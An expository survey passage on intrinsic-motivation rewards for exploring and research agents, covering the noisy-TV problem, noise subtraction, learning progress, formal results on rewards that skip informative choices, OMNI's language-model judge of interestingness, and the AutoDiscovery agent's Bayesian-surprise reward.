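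In grid mazes of four and six rooms, one of the agent's actions made about half of its next observation random. This greatly reduced exploration by agents rewarded for plain prediction error but barely affected agents with noise subtraction. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the researchers added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Noise subtraction did best there too, but without the photographs, random network distillation and curiosity with inverse dynamics features both did better. Noise subtraction also got the agent out of the Bank Heist trap. One version, which predicted raw pixels, learned that the police wouldn't chase it if it robbed no banks, which let it explore undisturbed. It covered the maze well in four of its five runs and more or less stopped exploring in the fifth.

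The method assumes that the network can distinguish prediction errors caused by randomness from those caused by too little experience, which is hardest in places the agent has barely seen. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates may be unreliable there. If the network wrongly predicts a high variance for an unfamiliar room, the agent loses its reward for exploring that room, although the curiosity reward is meant to encourage such exploration.

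Settings can also matter a great deal. In one set of grid-maze tests with the television present, agents found 92 new states when λ was 0.1 but only 5 when λ was 1. Without the television, the same change lowered the count only from 100 to 85, so a designer who chose λ under those conditions would have had little warning of the larger drop.

Bhaskara and Wang use a related method. They train a second network, which they call a critic, to estimate the error that will remain in each place after training, and they subtract this estimate from the current error. In their half-random grid, the final error was 1.86, compared with 1.74 for a version given the true noise level. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the correct value after 400 steps, long before the main network had learned the patterns. Learning that a cell is unpredictable is easier than learning what a predictable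 cell looks like. They haven't yet tried the method outside this grid, where half the cells were pure noise and the rest had no noise.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues returned to Schmidhuber's idea in 2025 with a method they call Learning Progress Monitoring. It also uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the error model predicts how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would have made:

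r_intrinsic = expected error of the previous version − actual error of the current version

Both errors are on a logarithmic scale. At the random screen, the error model learns the previous version's average error. The current version has the same average error, so the rewards cancel out over time. Because the error model learns from many past errors, it avoids the problem in the cat example, where two versions were compared on one lucky image.

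Hou and colleagues first tested the method without an agent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When the network was given a 0, the next image was always the same 0, and when it was given a 1, the next image was a random digit from 2 to 9. The method's rewards for both cases reached zero after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps, and until then its rewards for the two cases differed, so an agent would have preferred the random digits for a while.

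In the second test, agents explored a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states. Learning Progress Monitoring covered the most states when one wall showed static (1,434) and when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340). In the maze without noise, the best method covered 1,276 states, just ahead of Learning Progress Monitoring. That method rewards observations that are far from those the agent has already met in the same episode.

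In Atari games, an idle action again triggered random photographs. Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons, and the photographs lowered its Space Invaders score by only 3.9%. The method that scored best in the ordinary version of that game fell to zero when the photographs were added.

A test with a simulated car in a valley shows that this robustness can have a drawback. The table gives the percentage of the car's possible positions and speeds that five of the seven methods covered.

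| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several networks | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Prediction error with inverse dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |

Without noise, ordinary prediction error covered considerably more than Learning Progress Monitoring, which makes sense because in a predictable world every error is a reason to explore. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered the most, but its results varied by about 15 points across only five runs, so its lead over disagreement may be due to chance. Noise subtraction lost more than half its coverage here, though it had lost little in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' grid mazes. The method is very sensitive to its settings, so part of that difference may come from how Hou and colleagues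 configured it.

Learning Progress Monitoring depends on the error model keeping up with the dynamics model. If the estimate of past errors is too high for a noisy place, the agent is rewarded for progress it hasn't made. Hou and colleagues also prove a link between their reward and information gain, but the proof assumes that the noise follows the same bell curve everywhere, which isn't true of random photographs. A later section covers proofs about which rewards agents can earn from noise. Even a perfect measure of learning progress would reward learnable trivia, such as the alloy tests at 601 °C and 602 °C.

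### Disagreement among several networks

The disagreement method, which came second in the noisy valley, trains several networks on the same experience and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. In a new place, the predictions differ. In front of static, the networks should all eventually predict the same average grey picture, so the reward should disappear even though the predictions are still wrong.

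In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) refined this reward so that an agent planning a route gets less credit for a step that would teach it the same thing as an earlier step. They tested it in grid mazes with a television the agent could trigger. The methods that didn't use several networks almost stopped succeeding, while the new reward and an older disagreement reward kept succeeding throughout training. The comparison didn't include noise subtraction or Learning Progress Monitoring. In one of the mazes without a television, a simpler reward for visiting varied states led to about twice as many successes as the new reward.

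The networks agree about static only after they have seen enough of it. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' tests, rewarding disagreement kept agents from being trapped by the television in grid mazes but not in Super Mario Bros. or Space Invaders, where the screen could show many more distinct images. The researchers suggest that disagreement stops being a good measure of ignorance when a trap contains so many new images. This method also takes more computation, because the agent has to train and run several networks instead of one or two.

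## The alarm machine: agents that maximise their reward and skip the informative choice

An agent that stops in front of a television may have a bad reward, or it may have learned badly from a good one. It is hard to tell which from experiments with trained agents. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, avoid this problem by assuming agents that maximise their reward perfectly. They work out which strategies collect the most of a given reward, then ask what an agent following one of them would learn. Their main example is an imaginary machine with an alarm. For several well-known rewards, every best strategy passes up information that the agent could have got by pressing a button.

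### The machine and the test

The alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or it never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, though not when, and the display then stays blank. In play mode, the machine gives no report, but the display stays on. At each display step, the agent presses a button to pick one of two digits, and the machine adds one of two colours at random. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it learns nothing from the display. In both modes, display steps alternate with alarm steps, when the agent observes whether the alarm rings.

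Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by the records agents produce. Strategy A explores at least as well as strategy B if someone with a long enough record from A, and a source of random numbers, could produce records with the same statistics as B's. This person doesn't know the truth about the alarm, and their method has to work whatever the truth is. A explores strictly better than B if it is also impossible to produce records like A's from B's in this way.

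A forger can easily fake a play record from an inspection record by copying the alarm observations, following the playing agent's rule for pressing buttons, and picking the colours at random. To fake an inspection record from a play record, the forger has to supply the machine's report. That is easy if the alarm has already rung. But after a thousand silent steps, the play record looks the same whether the alarm will ring at the next step or never. If the forger then writes "will ring" with probability q, the report is wrong with probability q if the alarm never rings and 1 − q if it rings later, so in one of the two cases the error is at least 1/2. A longer record doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later still. Inspection therefore explores strictly better than play.

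This standard is strict because it depends on the forger's worst case. For rewards that depend on beliefs, Viteri and colleagues give the agent a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first alarm step, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent that keeps playing puts the chance of a later alarm at only 1 in 1,025. On average over its starting beliefs, the agent eventually learns by playing almost everything it would learn by inspecting, and skipping inspection only delays that learning. How much that matters depends on how bad it would be to miss a late alarm.

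### What surprise pays in each mode

The surprise reward from the television example is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent gave to what it saw. In both modes, the first observation has four equally likely values, so the reward is 2 bits. After inspection, one of those bits is the answer about the alarm and the other is a random colour, whereas in play mode both are noise.

From then on, the agent gets 1 bit of reward at each display step in play mode, because the colour is random, and none after inspection. It also gets more reward at the alarm steps in play mode, because it knows less about the alarm. The table gives the average reward in bits.

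| Step | After inspection | In play mode |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 |
| First display step | 0 | 1 |
| First alarm step | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Second display step | 0 | 1 |
| Second alarm step | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Third display step | 0 | 1 |
| Third alarm step | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Total after 500 steps of each kind | 3 | 504 |

Over the whole run, the alarm steps give a reward of about 1 bit after inspection and 2 bits in play mode. The difference is the bit that the inspecting agent learned at startup, so both agents learn about 2 bits in total about the alarm. Nearly all of the playing agent's lead comes from the 500 random colours.

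Agents often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every such γ, the strategies that maximise total surprise are exactly those that never inspect. Making the agent more or less patient doesn't help, because play gives at least as much surprise at every step.

### Counts and empowerment

The count bonus of 1/√N fails for a similar reason. After inspection, all but at most two of the agent's observations are blank, while play keeps producing a wider mix. In any finite run of 64 or more observations, every strategy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection. By the bounds in the proof, an agent that inspects can earn at most 202 over 10,000 observations, while one that keeps pressing the same play button earns at least 278. If the run never ends, strategies can't be compared by their total or average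 bonus, because every strategy has an infinite total and an average of zero per step.

Empowerment rewards an agent for control. Suppose the agent picks a sequence of actions in advance, carries it out, and looks only at the last observation. Its empowerment is the largest amount of information that this observation could carry about the actions:

empowerment = max I(actions; last observation)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the observation reduces uncertainty about the actions, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. In play mode the agent can set the digit, so its empowerment is 1 bit whenever the last observation comes from the display. At other times, and always after inspection, it is zero. Once again, every strategy that maximises the discounted total or the long-run average skips inspection, giving up the answer to keep control of the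 digit. The random colours play no part this time, because they don't affect empowerment.

Viteri and colleagues also construct small, separate worlds in which three other rewards fail. In one, the agent is rewarded for spreading its visits evenly over the possible states. It can run a test that shows how its world works, or it can move to a random state and stay there. The test always leads to the same state in a given world, which makes the visits less even, so every strategy that maximises the reward skips the test and moves at random.

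### Knowledge-seeking agents

The result for surprise has a precedent in work on knowledge-seeking agents, idealised agents with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to learn about their environment. In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring introduced one that favoured observations to which it assigned a low probability. Orseau later conceded in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, that this agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever" (MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013).

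The design does work in a deterministic world, where the same actions always have the same results. Every surprise there comes from the agent's ignorance, so seeking surprise is nearly the same as seeking information. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that both kinds of agent eventually act optimally there.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced surprise with information gain for worlds with randomness in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. They show that the new agent doesn't count noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. John Aslanides demonstrates the difference in *AIXIjs* (2017) on a grid with a source of random observations beside the agent's starting point. Two surprise-seeking agents stayed to watch the noise and stopped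 exploring, while the information-gain agent explored normally.

The guarantee about untaken actions covers only what the agent could still do from its current position. An agent that has started the alarm machine in play mode can no longer ask for the report, so the guarantee doesn't cover that choice. Viteri and colleagues compare strategies from the beginning, so a lost opportunity counts against a strategy.

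### Paying for each change of belief

Information gain isn't the only way to measure how far an observation moves an agent's beliefs. Orseau and colleagues also considered adding up the absolute changes in probability across all the hypotheses:

r_intrinsic = Σ |p_after − p_before|

This reward favours inspection on the alarm machine, as does information gain at every discount. But Viteri and colleagues found a second machine on which this reward fails. The machine hides four bits, with all sixteen combinations equally likely. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between seeing all four bits at once and seeing only three of them, one at a time.

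When the agent sees everything at once, the probability of the true possibility rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other fifteen fall from 1/16 to 0, which adds another 15/16, so the reward is 1.875. When the agent sees a single bit, half of the remaining possibilities drop to zero and the other half double in probability. Each half contributes a change of 1/2, so the reward is 1. Three bits in a row give a total reward of 3, so the agent prefers the option that teaches it less. This holds for any agent with γ of at least 0.9. The Hellinger distance, a second measure from the same 2013 paper, also favours the three bits, with a reward of about 1.76 against 1.5 for seeing everything at once.

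Information gain gives a reward of 4 for the four bits and 3 for the three. Its average reward at each step equals the drop in the agent's uncertainty, so over several steps the intermediate values cancel, leaving the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. Absolute changes don't cancel. They add up like the distance on a car's odometer, which is higher after a winding route even if the car ends up closer to home.

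### When information gain rewards better exploration

Viteri and colleagues also prove that information gain succeeds when there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent initially gives every world a probability above zero and does not discount future rewards. Under these conditions, any strict improvement in exploration raises the expected total information gain. If some strategy explores at least as well as all the others, the strategies that maximise the reward are exactly those that explore this well. The theorem holds even if the agent can never identify its world with certainty. It also holds for the sum of squared changes in probability, called the Brier reward, and for any other reward whose total is the expected rise in a continuous, strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs. Such a score rises on average whenever an observation changes those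 beliefs.

The alarm machine breaks the first condition, because the delay can take infinitely many values. Information gain still favours inspection if there is a deadline or a discount. Without either, every strategy eventually collects the same 2 bits, so the reward no longer distinguishes inspection from play. On other machines, discounting is the problem, because an impatient agent may take 2 bits now over 3 bits later.

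To cover any set of worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score directly from the forger's errors:

J = 1 − Σ wⱼ · errorⱼ

Each errorⱼ measures how badly the agent's record reproduces the results of one experiment, and the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Every strict improvement in exploration raises J. But no general algorithm can compute J, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

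Simplified versions of J gave mixed results. In 22 small sets of worlds, agents made three observations, and a forger used them to imitate four-step experiments. A strategy chosen to minimise the average forging error had a lower worst-case error than one chosen by the Brier reward in 18 sets, an equal one in two and a higher one in two. An earlier test on ten sets measured how well the agents could answer yes-or-no questions about their world. In that test, a similar score tied with the Brier reward in five sets and did worse in the other five. J is more useful as a definition of good exploration than as a reward to train on.

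The theorem about information gain also assumes that the agent has a complete list of possible worlds and calculates its probabilities exactly, neither of which is true of a research agent.

### Compression progress and encryption

In the MIRI interview, Orseau claimed that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". An agent already knows anything it plants there, so finding it again teaches the agent nothing. An objection to Schmidhuber's compression progress suggests that an agent with limited computing power could get around this by planting something it can't decode.

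Compression progress is the reward for finding a shorter way to store past observations. Schmidhuber presented it at the 2009 Singularity Summit as the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour, according to a live blog of the talk in The New Atlantis (2009).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, recalls objecting during the questions afterwards (MIRI's *AI Alignment*). He agreed that science helps an agent compress its observations, but argued that the agent would get far more reward by building a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros with a secret key and then reveals the key.

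Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 128-bit key. The output looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Then the device displays the key. The agent can replace the stream with the key and a short encryption program, perhaps 5,000 bits together. It earns about 995,000 bits of progress, even though it already knew that the message was all zeros. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

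Yudkowsky's account gives no reply from Schmidhuber, and The New Atlantis doesn't mention the exchange. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) contains the fullest analysis. Looks thanks Schmidhuber for a discussion but doesn't report a reply either. The paper examines a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk, in which the agent first sees the output of a random-number program and then learns the seed that started it.

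Whether the trick works depends on how the agent scores its compression of the data. If only the length of the description counts, the agent can compress the stream before it sees the key. It stores the first part of the stream and a short program that tries every possible key until one reproduces that part, so seeing the key doesn't shorten the description. If running time also counts, but only logarithmically, Looks calculates that the gain is still tiny. The objection therefore fails against an ideal agent. But no real computer could try all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key. Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited computing power, and the trick works on them.

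In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) treat interestingness as a way to predict where future progress will come from. They study how predictable that progress is under different assumptions about the relation between a program's length and its running time.

Viteri and colleagues identify another problem with compression progress, which remains even with unlimited computing power. In their example, a machine has two buttons. One reveals a hidden bit that is part of how the world works, and the other tosses a coin. The machine then repeats the result of the agent's first press forever. A long run of the same bit is equally compressible whether it began with the hidden bit or the coin. Viteri and colleagues prove that for at least one of the two ways to wire the buttons, pressing the coin button is among the strategies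 that maximise total progress. The proof assumes that the compressor isn't told which button is which, and it doesn't rule out that the informative button does equally well.

### Information and importance

Inspecting the alarm machine is better whatever the agent later needs to know, because a record that can reproduce another is at least as useful for any decision. But research often involves choosing between different facts, and then neither record can reproduce the other. Viteri and colleagues give the example of a machine that lets an agent read one of two hidden bits and afterwards shows nothing. No strategy on this machine explores better than any other.

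Suppose the first bit records whether a new drug damages the liver, and the second records whether the batch number on the bottle is odd. If the agent considers both answers equally likely in each case, a perfect information reward gives it exactly 1 bit for either. If it could instead read the whole four-digit batch number, with all 10,000 possibilities equally likely, it would receive log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits and leave the drug untested. The agent really does learn the number, so it isn't mistaking noise for information.

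The weights in J could make the drug count for more, but the theorem holds for any positive weights, so the designer has to choose them. Looks suggests a similar weighting for compression progress, which would reward compressing the contents of books or images of human faces but not a pseudorandom sequence. Looks concedes that this is less elegant than Schmidhuber's principle. It is also harder to apply to research, where the weights would have to cover facts that nobody has discovered yet.

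## OMNI: using a language model to say what is interesting

An information reward is higher for learning a long batch number than for learning a drug's effect on the liver, unless a designer decides in advance which facts matter. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a language model to make that decision. Two of its four authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had invented novelty search, and OMNI partly addresses a weakness they had found in it.

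### Endless trivial variants

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search by evolving small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. They described each robot only by where it stopped, so a robot scored well if it stopped far from where earlier robots had stopped. In a maze with misleading dead ends, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. A reward for stopping close to the goal succeeded in only 3, because it favoured dead ends near the goal.

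Lehman and Stanley then removed two walls, so that robots could drive out into empty space. Novelty search now succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs.

To see why, suppose for simplicity that a robot's score is the distance from where it stops to the nearest place an earlier robot stopped. A robot that gets round a difficult corner inside the maze might stop two metres beyond any earlier robot and score 2. Another drives out through the gap, stops ten metres away and scores 10. The next two stop twenty and thirty metres out, and each also scores 10. Later robots can keep scoring 10 by driving ten metres further than the last, without learning anything about the maze. With no gap in the walls, the only unvisited spots they can reach are inside, and reaching them takes some skill at getting round corners.

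Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better in the open maze, with 2 successes in 100, so going back to an ordinary objective would not have helped.

### How OMNI chooses tasks

Zhang and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law applies to every hand-made measure of novelty, diversity or curiosity, not only to measures of distance. But people often recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, and they write a lot about what interests and bores them. A language model trained on that writing may have learned some of their judgement.

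OMNI uses the model to choose which tasks a reinforcement-learning agent should practise. It still needs a formula to find tasks of the right difficulty. It tests the agent regularly and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task, one of which responds more slowly to change:

learning progress = |recent success rate − slower success rate|

OMNI first adjusts both rates so that early gains on a difficult task count more than late gains on an easy one. Because the formula uses the absolute difference between the rates, the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.

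The language model then receives a description of the environment, a few examples of good choices and a list of the tasks the agent already does well. It labels each of the other tasks interesting or boring, and OMNI combines the label with learning progress:

weight = w · v

Here w rises with learning progress, and v is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. The agent's chance of practising a task is that task's share of the total weight. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same learning progress, the agent would spend 14% of its practice on the interesting tasks without the labels and more than 99% with correct labels.

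### Three simulated worlds

The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make tools. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones that differed from these only in a number, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed, to represent tasks beyond its current ability.

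The second world, BabyAI, is a grid of rooms where an agent follows up to five instructions in a row, such as opening a door and then picking up a key. The third, AI2-THOR, is a realistic simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed new tasks there and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them.

The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs with OMNI, with tasks chosen at random, and with learning progress alone. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two worlds and 60% in the kitchen.

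| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks together | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agents even learned more of the boring tasks, though they rarely practised them. To make a stone pickaxe, an agent must first collect materials several times.

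These are clear gains, but the Crafter experiments tested the language model on an easy distinction. Zhang and colleagues had already decided which tasks were boring, and the model had to identify them. It did so almost perfectly, since OMNI performed about as well as a version with an ideal judge. It also succeeded when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or rewordings of them, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the two baselines drew on randomly generated tasks, most of them too difficult. GPT-4 may therefore have helped mainly by proposing tasks the agent could do.

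### Later systems

OMNI's experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Later systems have given language models more to do. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a direct successor, had a model invent each task and write the code for the simulated world and its reward. A second check compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. In one run, a simulated robot learned 16 tasks and failed to learn 6, and the check rejected one.

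Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that left out both the request for interesting tasks and the check for whether tasks were interesting. The full system made more progress by their main measure, but that measure counts a task only if a language model judges it interesting, which favours the system that selects for such tasks. The full system also produced more varied tasks, which is more independent evidence. However, they measured variety by turning task descriptions into points on a map and counting how many cells the points filled, which is close to the kind of novelty measure OMNI was meant to improve on.

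In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and revise short programs that score how interesting mathematical concepts are, instead of judging the concepts directly. Lenat wrote the scoring rules for AM by hand. The model's programs did better than hand-written ones at discovering concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields. However, the system keeps the programs that lead to the most new concepts, so it still chooses its measures of interestingness by a simple count.

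*Hyperagents* (2026) aims for systems that improve both their products and the mechanisms that produce novelty and progress. Lenat had a similar ambition for Eurisko, and its heuristic H59 showed the risk of letting parts of a program change the records used to rate them.

### Can interestingness be measured?

None of these experiments compared a model's judgments with what experts choose in practice. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, made that comparison for mathematics, using Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. Some theorems in Mathlib stand out because contributors marked them as main results, they appear on curated lists such as "100 theorems", or they have names. Gangloff tested how often different methods rank such a theorem above an ordinary one from the same subfield. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

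| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Language model shown only the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Weighted combination of 15 features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Features and language model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

The features include the length of the statement, the depth of the chain of earlier results behind the proof, and the range of subfields the proof draws on. All are available as soon as someone has proved the theorem. Adding information about how often later proofs used the theorem made no difference.

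The results support half of OMNI's argument. No single feature did as well as the language model, but a combination of features, weighted to fit mathematicians' own choices, matched it. When the model was also given the proof, it tied with the combination on main results and named theorems and beat it only on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the model's knowledge of which theorems mathematicians teach and celebrate. In ordinary research papers, which leave many links between results implicit, the model did better than the features.

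Close variants were much harder to judge. For 1,467 theorems, Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial rewordings, and kept those that a computer could prove. With the trivial rewordings left out, the judge picked the real theorem only 45% of the time, against 26% for guessing. The weighted features seemed to do better, at 62%, but mainly because they used the text before each theorem, which its author had written to lead up to it. A research agent constantly has to make this kind of choice, since any result it finds has many close variants, and few are as obviously dull as collecting a seventh piece of wood. The judge was a mid-sized model from 2024, so a current one might do better.

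New definitions were even harder to judge, with the judge ranking Mathlib's main definitions above ordinary ones only 55% of the time. Ranking them by later use was right 68% of the time, but an agent doesn't have that information when it proposes a concept.

### Disagreement and optimisation

In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) reject interestingness as a reward for their research agent, which the next section describes, mainly because people disagree about what is interesting. They cite studies of peer review in which scientists often disagree, and argue that an automated version of such a subjective standard would be unreliable.

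Agarwal and colleagues also ran the agent with four rewards, one of which was a language model's judgment of how interesting each hypothesis was. People then rated the hypotheses for interestingness, and the average was between 0.73 and 0.76 whichever reward the agent had used, so rewarding interestingness gained nothing by this measure. They conclude that "interestingness" has no clear meaning. But the raters may have been generous to almost everything, and the averages could be similar even if the raters agreed completely about each hypothesis.

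Gangloff's data suggest that people can share a standard and still choose differently. Any two of the three groups of Mathlib theorems have only 3% to 10% of their combined members in common. Yet a single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the above-chance predictive power of each group's own weights. Such a score may be good enough to discard dull results but not to pick the best of the rest.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to using a human standard of what is interesting. The language model in OMNI estimates what a person would want to learn next, but a machine with different knowledge might learn more from something else. This is a serious problem for training agents and a lesser one for research, which people are supposed to understand or use. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber also doubt that a language model can recognise dead ends in areas that human intuition has not explored, and research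 often leads into such areas.

Goodhart's law also applies to the model's judgements. In Crafter, the tasks came from a fixed list, so nothing was searching for descriptions that the model would misjudge. Zhang and colleagues expect the judgements to become unreliable under such a search, for example if a developer trains a task generator to produce whatever the model judges interesting. They suggest collecting new human ratings and retraining the model as often as necessary. Fooling a language model is probably harder than driving another ten metres to raise a distance score, so the model may withstand more optimisation, but OMNI's experiments don't show how much more. A later section describes an idea generator that a developer trained against a judge.

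### Technical choices or choices of value

Each of these measures depends on a choice. The designer of a novelty search decides which features make two results different, and a reward for surprise depends on whose beliefs are supposed to change. A language model's rating of how interesting a result is depends on whose writing it was trained on.

Such choices are arguably technical, because experiments can settle them without relying on anyone's values. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its distance from the goal instead of its position, robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as identical, and successes fell from 39 of 40 to 11 of 40. Recording 200 positions along the route instead of only the last one made no significant difference.

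Gangloff's results strengthen this case. Giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights did not improve the predictions. Weights from Mathlib also worked in Metamath, a library that another community built on a different logic. They predicted which Metamath theorems were on the "100 theorems" list almost as well as Metamath's own weights did (76.9% against 77.8%). If interestingness were purely a matter of taste, the weights should not have transferred so well. Like speed, surprise is always relative to something, but it can be a matter of fact once we specify what it is relative to.

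One reason to think these are choices of value is that they depend on a goal. Lehman and Stanley could say which description worked better because they knew where the robot was supposed to go in the maze. Open-ended research has no agreed goal, and Amayuelas and colleagues point out that the agent has to choose its own lines of inquiry. Even in Crafter, what counted as interesting depended on a purpose. Zhang and colleagues left out sleeping and planting because they had removed the need to survive, but both matter in the original game.

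Mathematicians also disagree about purpose. Gangloff contrasts G. H. Hardy, who valued mathematics for having no use, with the physicist Eugene Wigner, who was amazed by how useful it is. The people whose choices Gangloff studied all do mathematics today, and most share an education and a canon, so they may agree because they learned to value the same things. Gangloff therefore calls their agreement intersubjective, not objective. In Metamath, the shared weights rank substantial results such as Sylow's theorems highly but put elementary laws, such as the commutative law, below ordinary results, an order that an engineer might well reverse.

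The choice of whose beliefs to use can matter just as much. Suppose a language model gives a folk remedy a 10% chance of working, while nurses who have used it for years give it 90%. A trial then produces a result that is 81 times as likely if the remedy works as if it doesn't. The model's probability rises to 90%, a Bayesian surprise of about 2.5 bits. The nurses' probability rises to 99.9%, a surprise of only 0.14 bits. Both figures are correct, but an agent rewarded for the model's surprise would earn about 18 times as much from the trial as one rewarded for the nurses' surprise. Whether it is worth spending money to convince medical journal readers of something nurses already believe is a value judgment.

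The same goes for the text a language model is trained on. If researchers have written far more about one disease than another, a model trained on their work may rate questions about the first as more interesting, even if the second kills more people. More training data would not necessarily correct this, because the model might be reflecting the literature accurately.

The technical case holds once people agree on what the research is for, because they can then test which measure serves that purpose best. Without that agreement, any choice of measure favours some purposes over others, so none of the three is a neutral guide to open-ended research. They differ in how easily a user can see and change what they favour. Gangloff's explicit weights give higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on deep chains of earlier results. Someone who cares more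 about applications can fit new weights to engineers' choices. A language model's rating comes with no list of weights, and the model's explanation may not reveal what determined the score.

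## AutoDiscovery: surprise as the reward for a research agent

A language model's rating of interestingness is hard to check, partly because people disagree about what is interesting. AutoDiscovery, a research agent that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead asks a language model whether a hypothesis is true, tests the hypothesis on real data, and asks the model again. If the answer changes, the agent earns a reward for surprise and looks for similar hypotheses.

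Users give AutoDiscovery a dataset but no research question. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which developed the system with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, put it online in February 2026. By late May, users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses in fields from oncology to music cognition, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026).

### From a hypothesis to a reward

In each round, the language model proposes an experiment, such as a regression on certain columns of the dataset, and a hypothesis that predicts the result. AutoDiscovery then measures the model's belief in the hypothesis by asking it the same true-or-false question 30 times, with some randomness in its answers, and counting how often it answers "true".

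Next, the model writes Python code for the experiment and gets up to six attempts to make it work. Separate prompts have it summarise the output and check the work against the plan. Finally, AutoDiscovery asks the true-or-false question another 30 times, this time with the results in the prompt.

The two counts give two probability distributions for how likely the data are to support the hypothesis:

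before = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

Here n is the number of times AutoDiscovery asks the question in each set, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of "true" answers before and after the test. A Beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its mean is the first number in the brackets divided by the sum of both, and the curve gets narrower as the numbers grow. The second distribution includes both sets of answers, so the model's original belief still counts. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two curves:

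BS = D_KL(after ‖ before)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gave one bit for the alloy test in the first section. Suppose the model answers "true" 9 times out of 30 before the test and 27 times out of 30 after it. The mean rises from 10/32 ≈ 0.31 to 37/62 ≈ 0.60, and the Bayesian surprise is about 7.9 bits. AutoDiscovery counts a surprise only if the mean reaches or crosses 0.5, as it does here.

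In the original version, the reward was 1 for a surprise and 0 for anything else, however large the distance was. If the number of "true" answers went from 14 to 18, the mean moved from 0.47 to 0.53 and the agent got the full reward. If it went from 16 to 30, the mean moved from 0.53 to 0.76 and the agent got nothing. If a model answered "true" all 30 times before the test and "false" 29 times afterwards, the mean would end up at 0.52 and the agent would also get nothing, although the test had reversed the model's unanimous answer.

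Agarwal and colleagues revised the method in February 2026. The model now chooses from five answers, scored between 0 and 1, that run from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or declines to comment. The reward grows with the change in the mean belief. In one of Ai2's examples, the hypothesis was that breast cancer patients with mutations in the gene PIK3CA have fewer mutations in the gene TP53 than chance would predict. The mean belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82.

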